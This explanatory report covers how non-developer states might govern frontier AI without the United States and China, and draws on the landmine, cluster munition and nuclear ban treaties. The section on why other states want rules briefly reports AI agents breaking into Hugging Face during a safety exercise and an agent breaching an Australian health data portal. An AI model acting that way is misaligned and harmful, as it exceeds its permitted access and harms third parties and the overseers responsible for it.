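# Governing Advanced AI Without the States That Lead Its Development

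## What does governing AI without its leading developers mean?

Companies in the United States and China build almost all frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Neither government has accepted binding international limits on building it. Other states, international organisations and civil society groups have therefore begun to write rules without waiting for those two countries. Some of the rules they want are binding instruments, which are treaties or laws that create legal duties. Others are quasi-binding rules, which lack full legal force but use reporting duties, market access, funding or reputation to encourage compliance.

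The idea has been tried in weapons law, where the 1997 landmine treaty went ahead without the United States, Russia or China. The most visible example in AI is the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Norway and Finland launched on 21 September 2026. Neither leading developer state signed it. Most of the governments involved are middle powers, with enough wealth, market size or industrial position to influence others. But they are non-developer states, meaning that their companies do not build frontier AI, even if they build weaker models.

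### Who builds frontier AI

Training and running these models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so where the chips are is a rough measure of who can compete. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving about 18% for everyone else. Ownership is also concentrated, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The two leading states are also far from equal. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

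Counts of models give a similar picture. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 "notable" models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Hong Kong. The figures come from Epoch AI's hand-picked list, which is not a census. The list grows as researchers add to it, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites a later count by the South Korean science ministry of 59 models from the United States, 35 from China and 8 from South Korea.

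Most notable models are not frontier models, though. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, is a better measure of the frontier. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

The same data include a few models from elsewhere. Mistral Medium 3, a French model released in May 2025, scored 134.9. OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier, scored 146.8, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had scored 139.3 that January. Mistral's score was about the same as that of a model the American company Anthropic had released the previous October, which suggests a lag of about seven months. But the uncertainty range on Mistral's score is wide, and its lower end is slightly below the score of GPT-4, which was released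 in March 2023.

Differences in computing power and investment suggest that other states will find it hard to catch up with the United States and China. Dror Poleg, a commentator who charts Epoch AI's data, finds that the two countries accounted for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models as of August 2026. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven large AI computing centres. Brookings compares the hoped-for total of 30 billion euros in public and private funding with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026 alone.

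Some non-developer states are borderline cases. Epoch AI counts 45 large-scale models from the European Union and 42 from the United Kingdom. Part of the British total probably reflects Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American parent company. Epoch AI lists DeepMind's models under both countries. British law can reach DeepMind's offices and staff, and few other non-developer states have comparable reach. France has Mistral, and its president told the UN General Assembly that France intends to take part in the frontier race, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The European Union, the United Kingdom and France count as non-developers here because no company under their ultimate control has set the frontier, so France would change category if Mistral did.

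### What the two leading states are doing themselves

Washington and Beijing have a channel of their own. They agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported at the time. In September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* is similar: talks on risks and benefits, plus a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Beijing said that it "respects" the wording.)

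The planned US-China incident channel is modest, but it still has to be built. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at an advisory firm, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) breaking into computer systems in either country. The experts VOA consulted did not expect the talks to extend to comprehensive governance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

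At home the United States relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories wrote that it may "over time" make sense to turn these steps into law. For now each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common auditor and no single method of testing. In August 2026 the government reviewed its model-evaluation framework with the large developers but kept the text private, according to Fortune (2026), which also reported McGuire's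 complaint about "secret, voluntary rules".

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme of control" for AI. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* also reports that he said American representatives would legislate for Americans, adding, "You should do the same for your people." He was therefore rejecting global institutions, not national regulation.

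Even so, Washington may not welcome every joint effort by others. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August. The draft warns that membership of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

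At the same Council meeting, by contrast, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, promoted his country's own initiative for global AI governance and attacked the "quest for digital hegemony" of certain major powers, as dpa-AFX reported in *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. In July China had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Beijing therefore accepts international institutions for AI, at least those it has helped to design, but it has not accepted outside limits on its own laboratories.

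### Why other states want rules anyway

One motive is shared risk. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, including catastrophic misuse and loss of control over the systems (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Some harm has already crossed borders. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals.

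The other motive is that these states have no say in the leading states' decisions. In June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Brookings, the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until the government lifted the controls. Whatever the security case for the order, customers in Tokyo or Berlin lost a service through a decision their governments had no part in. Kratsios's formula does little to help them, because the members of Congress who legislate on frontier laboratories answer only to Americans.

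### What treaty law allows

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state that has not consented. Article 35 adds that a treaty can impose an obligation on an outside state only if the parties intend it to and that state accepts expressly and in writing. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts much of it as customary law. If 100 states agreed to cap the training of frontier models and the United States did not join the treaty, it would have no obligations under it. Neither would a laboratory in California, because a treaty of this kind puts duties on states, which then have to pass laws for the companies under their jurisdiction.

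A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. It first signs, which signals that it intends to join. The treaty's terms do not bind it yet, but it must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime (Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties). It then ratifies, formally consenting to be bound, often after a domestic vote. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve. A state that missed the signing period can normally accede later, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

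A treaty enters into force only when it meets a condition its drafters choose, often a simple number of ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China. Both have signed but not ratified it, and the treaty is still not in force. A group that wants to govern AI without the leading developers has to avoid a clause that makes entry into force depend on them.

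Any participating state can block a decision that requires consensus, but it can be outvoted where decisions are made by vote. The Vienna Convention's default for adopting a treaty text at an international conference is a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. The UN General Assembly also decides by vote, but its resolutions on matters like AI are recommendations. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

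States that cannot agree on a treaty often turn to soft law, meaning declarations, principles and guidelines that create expectations without legal duties. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, compares AI governance with the rules for state conduct in cyberspace. A UN expert group first met in 2004 and by 2015 had produced 11 voluntary norms, including one that states should not attack critical infrastructure. The group deadlocked in 2016–17, and two rival processes followed, both of which reaffirmed the same norms in 2021. The columnist, a defence and technology adviser, thinks the norms were worth having because they built habits of consultation, but he doubts there is time to spend a decade developing norms for AI.

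A rule can bind a state that never signed a treaty if it becomes customary international law, which forms when states follow a practice generally and consistently because they believe the law requires it. The International Court of Justice held in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969 that a treaty rule can become custom. But it looked for practice that was extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For frontier AI, those states would surely include the United States and China, so a custom that formed without them would be hard to prove.

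Even if a custom becomes law, a "persistent objector", meaning a state that objected openly and consistently while the rule was forming, is generally not bound by it. There is no such exemption from a few fundamental norms, such as the ban on genocide. Kratsios's speech is the kind of objection that a persistent objector puts on record, but he objected to global control in general, and a narrower rule would need a separate objection.

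### How a rule could reach a laboratory in California

The basic objection is that a treaty among non-developer states would bind only governments that have nothing to restrain, while those with frontier laboratories carried on as before. The Indian Express columnist applies this objection to China. Developers across Asia, Africa and Latin America already use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a regime that governed only Western companies would not cover those models. He expects a regime without Beijing to become a Western club and provoke a rival Chinese bloc of standards.

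Supporters therefore need a way for the rule to affect companies in states that stayed out. They have four candidates, each still a hypothesis.

The most direct path is through market access rules, which a company must meet to sell in a jurisdiction, wherever it is based. The EU's AI Act works this way. An American company with customers in Toronto has to follow Canadian law when it serves them, whether or not the United States has joined any treaty. If the company then finds it cheaper to maintain one version of a model than two, Americans get the Canadian safeguards as well. Brookings writes that access to the European market has changed the behaviour of large American technology companies, which is encouraging, but the claim is about technology firms in general. A company can also keep a product out of a market with demanding rules. Sales rules also do little to constrain a model that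 its developer uses only internally, yet the Hugging Face break-in happened during an exercise, not while a customer was using the model.

Non-developer states also supply inputs to AI development. Brookings lists lithography systems (the machines that print circuits onto chips), optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea, and Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. An input that has few suppliers and is hard to replace is a chokepoint, and its suppliers could in principle attach conditions to it. Brookings advises against using these positions to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation. The United States could retaliate with its own controls, since its rules already cover some foreign-made equipment that contains American technology. Smuggling also weakens controls on inputs. Epoch AI's median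 estimate is that, despite American export controls, smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power.

Stigma, the political and reputational damage attached to a practice that many states have condemned, works without any legal hold on the company. If 100 states declared it unacceptable to release a frontier model without outside testing, investors, employees or insurers might begin to treat it as unacceptable too, including in California. The heads of the large laboratories seem to care how they look on this subject. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) describes them pleading with the UN to set controls on the technology they are building. It is unclear whether they would accept commercial losses to protect that reputation, particularly with a president who had dismissed such warnings in his General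 Assembly speech the day before.

The slowest path is later accession. Non-developer states could write the agreement now and leave it open, so that the United States or China could join after a change of government or a serious accident. The Indian Express columnist has doubts about a regime without China but still recommends this approach to the middle powers. Terms mild enough to attract the absent states may not restrain anyone, while strict terms may keep them away for good. Leaving the agreement open also doesn't guarantee that they will join. The United States signed the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996, and thirty years later the Senate has still not approved it.

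## How were weapons banned without the great powers?

Between 1997 and 2017, groups of mostly small and middle-sized states negotiated three treaties that banned anti-personnel landmines, then cluster munitions, then nuclear weapons outright. The United States, Russia and China joined none of them. Campaigners and lawyers call this approach humanitarian disarmament. *Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Pytlak and colleagues, 2023) defines it as preventing and remedying the human and environmental harm that arms inflict, by creating norms. In practice, willing states have made such law with civil society and justified it by the harm to people.

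Bonnie Docherty writes in *Ending Civilian Suffering* that older disarmament treaties, from the 1970s until the end of the Cold War, aimed mainly to keep states secure. A treaty's purpose affects who has to take part. A treaty limiting two rivals' missiles is useless unless both join, but a ban on laying mines does some good in every country that joins, whatever the largest armies do.

Much of the detail on the three negotiations comes from a 2022 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Human Rights Watch helped found the landmine campaign and wrote the report to argue for a similar treaty on autonomous weapons. The report's dates and counts are useful, but its explanation of why the negotiations succeeded is a participant's account.

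### Landmines: the Ottawa process, 1996–97

States first tried to deal with landmines through the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that has a separate protocol for each kind of weapon and whose members decide by consensus. By the mid-1990s mines were maiming civilians in Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia, and UNICEF, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the UN Secretary-General all wanted a total ban. The CCW's first review conference ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with only a stricter protocol. It still allowed armies to lay mines that metal detectors could find, but mines outside marked and guarded areas had to destroy or disable themselves after a set time. During the conference a frustrated Austrian delegate, Werner Ehrlich, had informally drafted a complete ban.

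Canada hosted a meeting of 75 states in Ottawa that October. To take part, governments had to endorse a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban. On the last day, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged the delegates to negotiate a treaty and return to sign it by the end of 1997. His challenge began treaty negotiations outside an existing UN forum, which Casey-Maslen (2010), in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, calls a "freestanding process".

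Canada led the process with Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. They held preparatory meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Johannesburg between February and May 1997. In June, 154 countries attended a conference in Brussels, according to an introduction to the treaty on the legal database lagen.nu. On the closing day, 97 of them signed the Brussels Declaration, which called for formal negotiations based on the Austrian draft. States that did not sign could attend those negotiations, in Oslo, only as observers.

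The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), had been the first to describe mines as a humanitarian problem and to call for a ban. It was an observer in Oslo, where mine survivors and military veterans lobbied delegates inside and outside the hall. One American negotiator complained that NGO delegations were sitting around the table in "a free for all".

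The United States had joined the process late, in August. It wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula, changes to the definition of a mine, and terms that would have delayed the treaty's entry into force. The conference could have changed the text by a two-thirds vote but never needed to vote. The American proposals found too little support, and President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign. On 18 September, 89 states adopted the treaty.

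On 3 and 4 December 1997, 121 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, according to Human Rights Watch, though the political scientist Richard Price gives 122. Three of them ratified it at the same time, the campaign's coordinator recalled in Santa Clara University's *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999 without the United States, Russia or China. Before it did, JCIE, a Japanese policy institute, published remarks by Ann Florini, who said that civil society had never before organised a security treaty over the objections of the major military powers.

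### Cluster munitions: the Oslo process, 2007–08

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs over a wide area. Some of them fail to explode on landing and then act much like landmines. In 2003 the members of the CCW adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded weapons of every kind, but it did not restrict cluster munitions. Israel used them heavily in Lebanon in the summer of 2006. At the CCW's third review conference that November, several states blocked a proposal to negotiate a protocol on cluster munitions, which they could do because the CCW decides by consensus. Norway announced on the last day that it would start talks outside the CCW.

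Norway's partners were Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. In February 2007, 46 states met in Oslo and endorsed a declaration that set a deadline of the end of 2008 for banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The declaration did not specify which ones did. Conferences in Lima in May, Vienna in December and Wellington in February 2008 brought in more than 100 states. A state had to endorse a declaration adopted in Wellington to negotiate at the final conference, in Dublin. That declaration welcomed a draft treaty dated 21 January 2008 as the starting point (reproduced in Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, *Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions*, 2008).

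The core group also kept control of the draft. Norway and its partners took suggestions after each conference and rewrote the text themselves. In many UN negotiations, by contrast, the draft includes every disputed option in square brackets, so a state can keep its preferred wording in the text until the last day. The Dublin rules again allowed a two-thirds vote on matters of substance, and the conference president could have put the whole treaty to a vote if talks broke down. But on 30 May 2008 the 107 participating states adopted the convention by acclamation, without a vote.

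NGOs worked together as the Cluster Munition Coalition. According to Human Rights Watch, a member, the NGOs had almost the same status as states but could not formally propose wording or adopt the final text. The UN Development Programme helped Norway sponsor delegates from poorer countries.

The participants included states that produced or stockpiled cluster munitions, as well as states such as Laos and Lebanon that had unexploded ones in their fields. The United Kingdom arrived in Dublin hoping to keep some of its weapons and agreed during the conference to give them up. The United States, Russia and China stayed away. Ninety-four states signed the convention in Oslo on 3 December 2008, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010.

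### Nuclear weapons: from Oslo in 2013 to New York in 2017

The nuclear ban took longer and went through the United Nations. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and requires them to pursue disarmament negotiations. Its members meet every five years to review progress, and they make decisions by consensus. Many states without nuclear weapons had come to believe the five were modernising their arsenals instead of giving them up. In 2010 the review conference expressed concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of the weapons.

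Three governments built on that phrase by hosting conferences on what nuclear weapons do to people and the environment. Norway held the first in Oslo in March 2013, Mexico the second in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria the third in Vienna that December. Delegates heard from victims and technical experts. At the Vienna conference, Austria pledged to seek new law to prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons, and 127 states endorsed the pledge.

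The next review conference, in 2015, failed to agree on a final document. Supporters of a ban then moved to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. There, 138 states voted to set up a working group, which in 2016 recommended a negotiating conference open to all. That October, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the conference's mandate by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and China abstained. The full Assembly confirmed the mandate on 23 December.

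Delegations from 132 states met in New York for a week in March 2017 and then for three weeks in June and July. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa formed the core group. The NGO coalition, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), could attend open sessions, but neither it nor the ICRC could attend the closed meetings on the final wording. Using a UN forum gave the talks a mandate from the whole membership but gave civil society less access than it had in Dublin.

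On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained, according to an introduction on lagen.nu. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, nor did most of their allies, including Canada and Norway, which had led the earlier processes to ban landmines and cluster munitions. The treaty entered into force in January 2021.

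### A shared method

All three campaigns began by changing what the argument was about. *Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price, 1998), a study of the landmine campaign, describes how the burden of proof shifted from campaigners to governments. Governments had to explain in public why the military benefit of mines justified so many injured civilians, and campaigners did not have to prove that mines were useless in war. Price also stresses what he calls grafting, in which campaigners attached the new rule to one that states already accepted, the old prohibition on weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The change made relevant the expertise of surgeons, mine clearers and survivors, which defence ministries lacked, and gave countries that owned no mines a reason to speak.

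The negotiations then drew mainly states that supported a ban. The declarations in Ottawa, Brussels, Oslo and Wellington each committed governments to that goal before they could negotiate the details. The General Assembly could not exclude any state from the 2017 talks, but their mandate was to prohibit nuclear weapons, and most states that rejected this aim did not attend. Human Rights Watch says this common purpose kept basic disagreements out of the talks.

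Self-selection, though, leaves out the states whose conduct matters most. Landmines allow an unusually clean comparison because two sets of rules on them emerged within about 16 months. The United States, Russia and China all eventually joined the CCW's amended protocol, which lets them keep mines, but none of them joined the ban. Supporters of the Ottawa process can reply that the alternative was a ban weakened to suit the United States, which might not have joined even then. Negotiators probably had to choose between a strong rule for most states and a weak one for nearly all.

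Public deadlines helped because a minister who had promised a treaty by a given date would look bad without one. The short timetables also gave opponents little time to organise. Axworthy's challenge left 14 months to produce a treaty, and the Oslo process took 15 months from its first conference to the adoption of the text. The nuclear talks also had fixed conference dates, but the campaign behind them had already run for years.

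The role of voting is harder to judge, because the first two conferences never voted. The possibility of a vote may still have encouraged compromise, since delegations that expected to lose had a reason to settle. Or it may have mattered little among governments that had already pledged to agree. Voting certainly mattered in 2017, because a consensus rule would have let the Netherlands block the text on its own.

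Finally, each treaty bans a whole category of weapon instead of regulating how armies use it. A ban is easier to explain and to monitor. If an army has a banned mine ready for use, its government has broken the treaty, and no one has to judge how carefully the army planned to use the mine. But drafters still have to define the category. The CCW's amended protocol covered mines "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near, which left room to argue about mines with two purposes. The drafters in 1997 dropped "primarily" but still left out anti-vehicle mines, even those fitted with devices that explode when someone tampers with the mine.

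Article 2 of the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) allows a larger exception. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, detects and engages a single target, and has electronic mechanisms both to destroy and to deactivate itself. These conditions spare certain advanced anti-tank weapons that several participating states owned. The negotiators banned the category of weapons whose effects they had found unacceptable, but they defined it partly to suit governments whose support they wanted to keep.

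Following these steps does not guarantee a treaty. Human Rights Watch draws its lessons from three campaigns that all ended in treaties. In *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, Krause (2014) compares a range of campaigns and finds that success also depends on uncertainty about policy, an issue that campaigners can reframe, substantial resources and strategic partners. A similar campaign over the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities has so far produced only a political declaration, though the International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) still lists it among the movement's achievements.

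### Clauses written for absent states

The drafters knew that the largest military powers would probably stay out, and they wrote several clauses with this in mind.

| | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | TPNW (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratifications for entry into force | 40 (Article 17) | 30 (Article 17) | 50 (Article 15) |
| Reservations | None (Article 19) | None (Article 19) | None (Article 16) |
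| Ban on assisting prohibited acts | Article 1(1)(c) | Article 1(1)(c) | Article 1(1)(e) |
| Duty to impose criminal penalties | Article 9 | Article 9 | Article 5(2) |
| Notice of withdrawal | Six months (Article 20) | Six months (Article 20) | 12 months (Article 17) |

The treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons needed ratification by 40, 30 and 50 states respectively to enter into force. Any states could make up the number, so no single state could hold up a treaty by refusing to ratify. The nuclear test-ban treaty, by contrast, is still not in force because it requires ratification by certain named states, and some of them have not ratified. A low threshold brings a treaty into force sooner, but the treaty can then take effect while covering few of the weapons it bans.

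The Mine Ban Treaty bars reservations, which are statements by which a state joins a treaty but exempts itself from part of it. Without the bar, a state could have joined and exempted one minefield or one type of mine, which is close to what the United States wanted for Korea. A government with a single serious objection therefore has to stay out altogether. States that join can still withdraw, but they must give their reasons, and a state at war when the notice period ends stays bound until the conflict is over. Five European states left the treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing national security.

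A ban on assistance extends a treaty's effect to dealings with states that have not joined. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, a party may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone, including the army of such a state, to do what the treaty forbids. A party therefore cannot help an American unit lay mines. The treaty's penal clause also requires each party to prevent and punish banned activity by people under its jurisdiction or on its territory, so private manufacturers there have to stop making mines.

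The ban on assistance created a problem for NATO members, because their soldiers serve alongside American ones. Canada and the United Kingdom dealt with it in 1997 by declaring that merely taking part in a joint operation did not count as assistance. The cluster convention addresses it in Article 21. The article's first two paragraphs require parties to encourage other states to join and to make their "best efforts" to discourage them from using cluster munitions. The third allows military cooperation with non-parties that might use them, so a Norwegian officer could plan a joint campaign with American forces that fire cluster munitions. The fourth still bars a party from developing, stockpiling, transferring or using the weapons itself, and from expressly requesting their use where the choice of munition is exclusively its own.

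Critics see a loophole. Sarens, in *Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, asks whether the permission to cooperate undermines the prohibition. Campaigners put more weight on the duties in the first half of Article 21. Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons law, points out that in 2015 the parties adopted an action plan that includes condemning documented use by "any actor". Both readings have support in the text. The third paragraph made it easier for NATO members to join the convention, and those that joined have a legal duty to press their ally to stop, though their best efforts may achieve little.

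The *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) is less accommodating. A party may not give, seek or receive help with a prohibited activity, threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow another state to station them on its territory. Article 12 requires parties to encourage others to join, but the treaty has no equivalent of Article 21 of the cluster convention, which permits military cooperation with non-parties. An ally that relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence would have to rethink that policy before joining.

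Article 4 of the treaty gives nuclear-armed states two ways to join. A state can disarm first, in which case an international authority verifies that it has irreversibly ended its programme. Or it can join while still armed, but it must then immediately take its weapons off operational status, submit a plan within 60 days for destroying them, and finish by a set deadline. The treaty left that deadline to the first meeting of the parties, which in 2022 chose ten years, with a possible extension. A state that hosts another state's weapons can also join first and then have them removed. No nuclear-armed or host state has yet used any of these routes.

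The three treaties differ most on verification, meaning independent checks that parties keep their commitments. Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty report each year on their stocks and minefields. If a dispute persists, they can vote to send up to nine experts to the country concerned on 72 hours' notice. The cluster convention also requires annual reports but does not provide for such missions. Under the TPNW, parties without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty does not name the body that would verify the dismantling of an arsenal, and leaves the parties to designate "a competent international authority". Its drafters could set out a path to disarmament, but they worked without the states that knew most about dismantling warheads.

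### Why the nuclear ban is a different case

Many of the governments that joined the Ottawa treaty on landmines and the Oslo treaty on cluster munitions agreed to destroy weapons they owned. They cleared their stockpiles, so the treaties had direct effects even without the great powers. None of the states that negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) had nuclear weapons to give up. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons holds up South Africa as an example, but South Africa dismantled its several bombs around 1990, long before the treaty existed. The parties to the TPNW mostly promised to remain without nuclear weapons, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty already required of nearly all of them. Any reduction in arsenals therefore depends on influencing states outside the treaty.

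The evidence of harm also differed. Negotiators in 1997 could write in the mine treaty's preamble that mines "kill or maim hundreds of people every week". Nuclear weapons had victims too, and the TPNW mentions the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the people affected by testing, but no state had used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Most of the harm the TPNW is meant to prevent lies in the future, so its preamble refers to detonation "by accident, miscalculation or design" and to the health of future generations.

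Lawyers disagree about whether the nuclear ban treaty still counts as humanitarian disarmament. The introduction to ICRC's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* presents it as a ban based on international humanitarian law. Docherty, in *A 'light for all humanity'*, treats the humanitarian approach as the catalyst and model for the negotiations. Evans, in *Questioning the Status of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the text also reflects the security concerns of states. The preamble supports him, since it says a world free of nuclear weapons serves "both national and collective security interests". The two accounts are compatible because a nuclear war would destroy states as well as people.

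The security argument for nuclear weapons also made the burden of proof harder to reverse. A general defending landmines had to weigh a modest military advantage against injuries that hospitals could count. Nuclear-armed governments claim that their weapons prevent wars between great powers, which would be an enormous benefit if true. Counting the injured cannot settle that claim or establish the probability of a future detonation.

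## Did the bans restrain states that stayed outside?

Supporters of the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons claim that the treaties also restrain governments that refused to join. The evidence is strongest for landmines, which the United States barely used for three decades while it rejected the treaty. There is weaker evidence for cluster munitions and almost none for nuclear weapons. Even for landmines, much of the restraint has disappeared since 2022, including among states that had joined the treaty.

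### How stigma is supposed to work

Until the 1990s armies treated mines as ordinary equipment. Once more than 120 governments had signed a treaty against them, a government that laid mines could expect campaigners to document it and other governments to ask about it. It then had to deny the charge, defend itself or stop. If this did enough damage to its relations with allies, legislators or lenders, military planners would begin to leave mines out of their plans. In time soldiers would stop training with them and factories would close, so even a government that no longer minded the criticism would need time to start using mines again.

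The political scientist Adam Bower develops this argument in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), a book on the Mine Ban Treaty and the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court. The United States, Russia and China belong to neither. Bower argues that such treaties can still change what governments regard as legitimate, because each new rule builds on older ones that the absent powers accept, much like the grafting that Price described. That makes it awkward for those powers to dismiss the new rule as irrelevant to them. Outsiders' statements therefore matter as well as their actions, because a government that asks for an exception, or promises to join one day, is treating the rule as something it has to answer to.

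If Bower is right, outsiders should use a banned weapon less than their military interests alone would suggest. This is hard to test because nobody can know how many mines an army would have laid without the treaty. Official explanations are easier to collect, but a government can express respect for a norm while still being willing to break it if it finds a reason.

### Landmines: American restraint and its end

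The United States is the most useful case because its policy is public and keeps changing. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* counts seven official policies since 1996. The table below draws mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy* (2022), Human Rights Watch's *Proposed US Landmine Transfers Gravely Threaten Civilians* (2024) and ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the landmine campaign's annual report.

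| Year | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| 1992 | A moratorium on exports of antipersonnel mines begins |
| 1994 | The United States is the first country to call for their "eventual elimination" |
| 1997 | President Clinton declines to sign the treaty because of Korea, but sets a goal of joining in 2006 |
| 2004 | President George W. Bush drops that goal and limits long-lasting mines to Korea until 2010 |
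| 2014 | President Obama ends production and purchases, and bars use outside Korea |
| 2020 | President Trump allows self-destructing or self-deactivating mines anywhere |
| 2022 | President Biden restores the limits outside Korea |
| 2024 | President Biden sends mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | President Trump rescinds the 2022 policy |

For most of this period, whether the rules were loose or strict made little difference to what American forces did. According to the Stimson Center, they used only one antipersonnel mine after the 1991 Gulf War, in Afghanistan in 2002. Commanders may have thought mines were not worth the political trouble, or they may have had no need of them, and the record of non-use is consistent with both explanations. The export moratorium is also weak evidence of the treaty's influence, because it began five years before the treaty existed.

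The wording of American policy is better evidence of influence. Under the 2022 policy, the United States promised not to "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone outside Korea to do what the treaty prohibits, a phrase taken from the treaty. In 2014 the White House said it was looking for solutions that would "ultimately allow us to accede" (DoD News, 2014). Officials who thought the treaty irrelevant would not have written this way. But the 2014 and 2022 policies both exempted Korea, where American planners most wanted mines.

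The United States kept this promise until mines looked useful in a war. On 20 November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, contradicting its own policy. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, said Ukraine needed them against Russian soldiers who advanced on foot to clear the way for vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy*. The Trump administration abandoned the policy in a memo that Amnesty International USA dates to 2 December 2025. The Department of War described mines in the memo as a "force multiplier" against enemies that may outnumber US forces.

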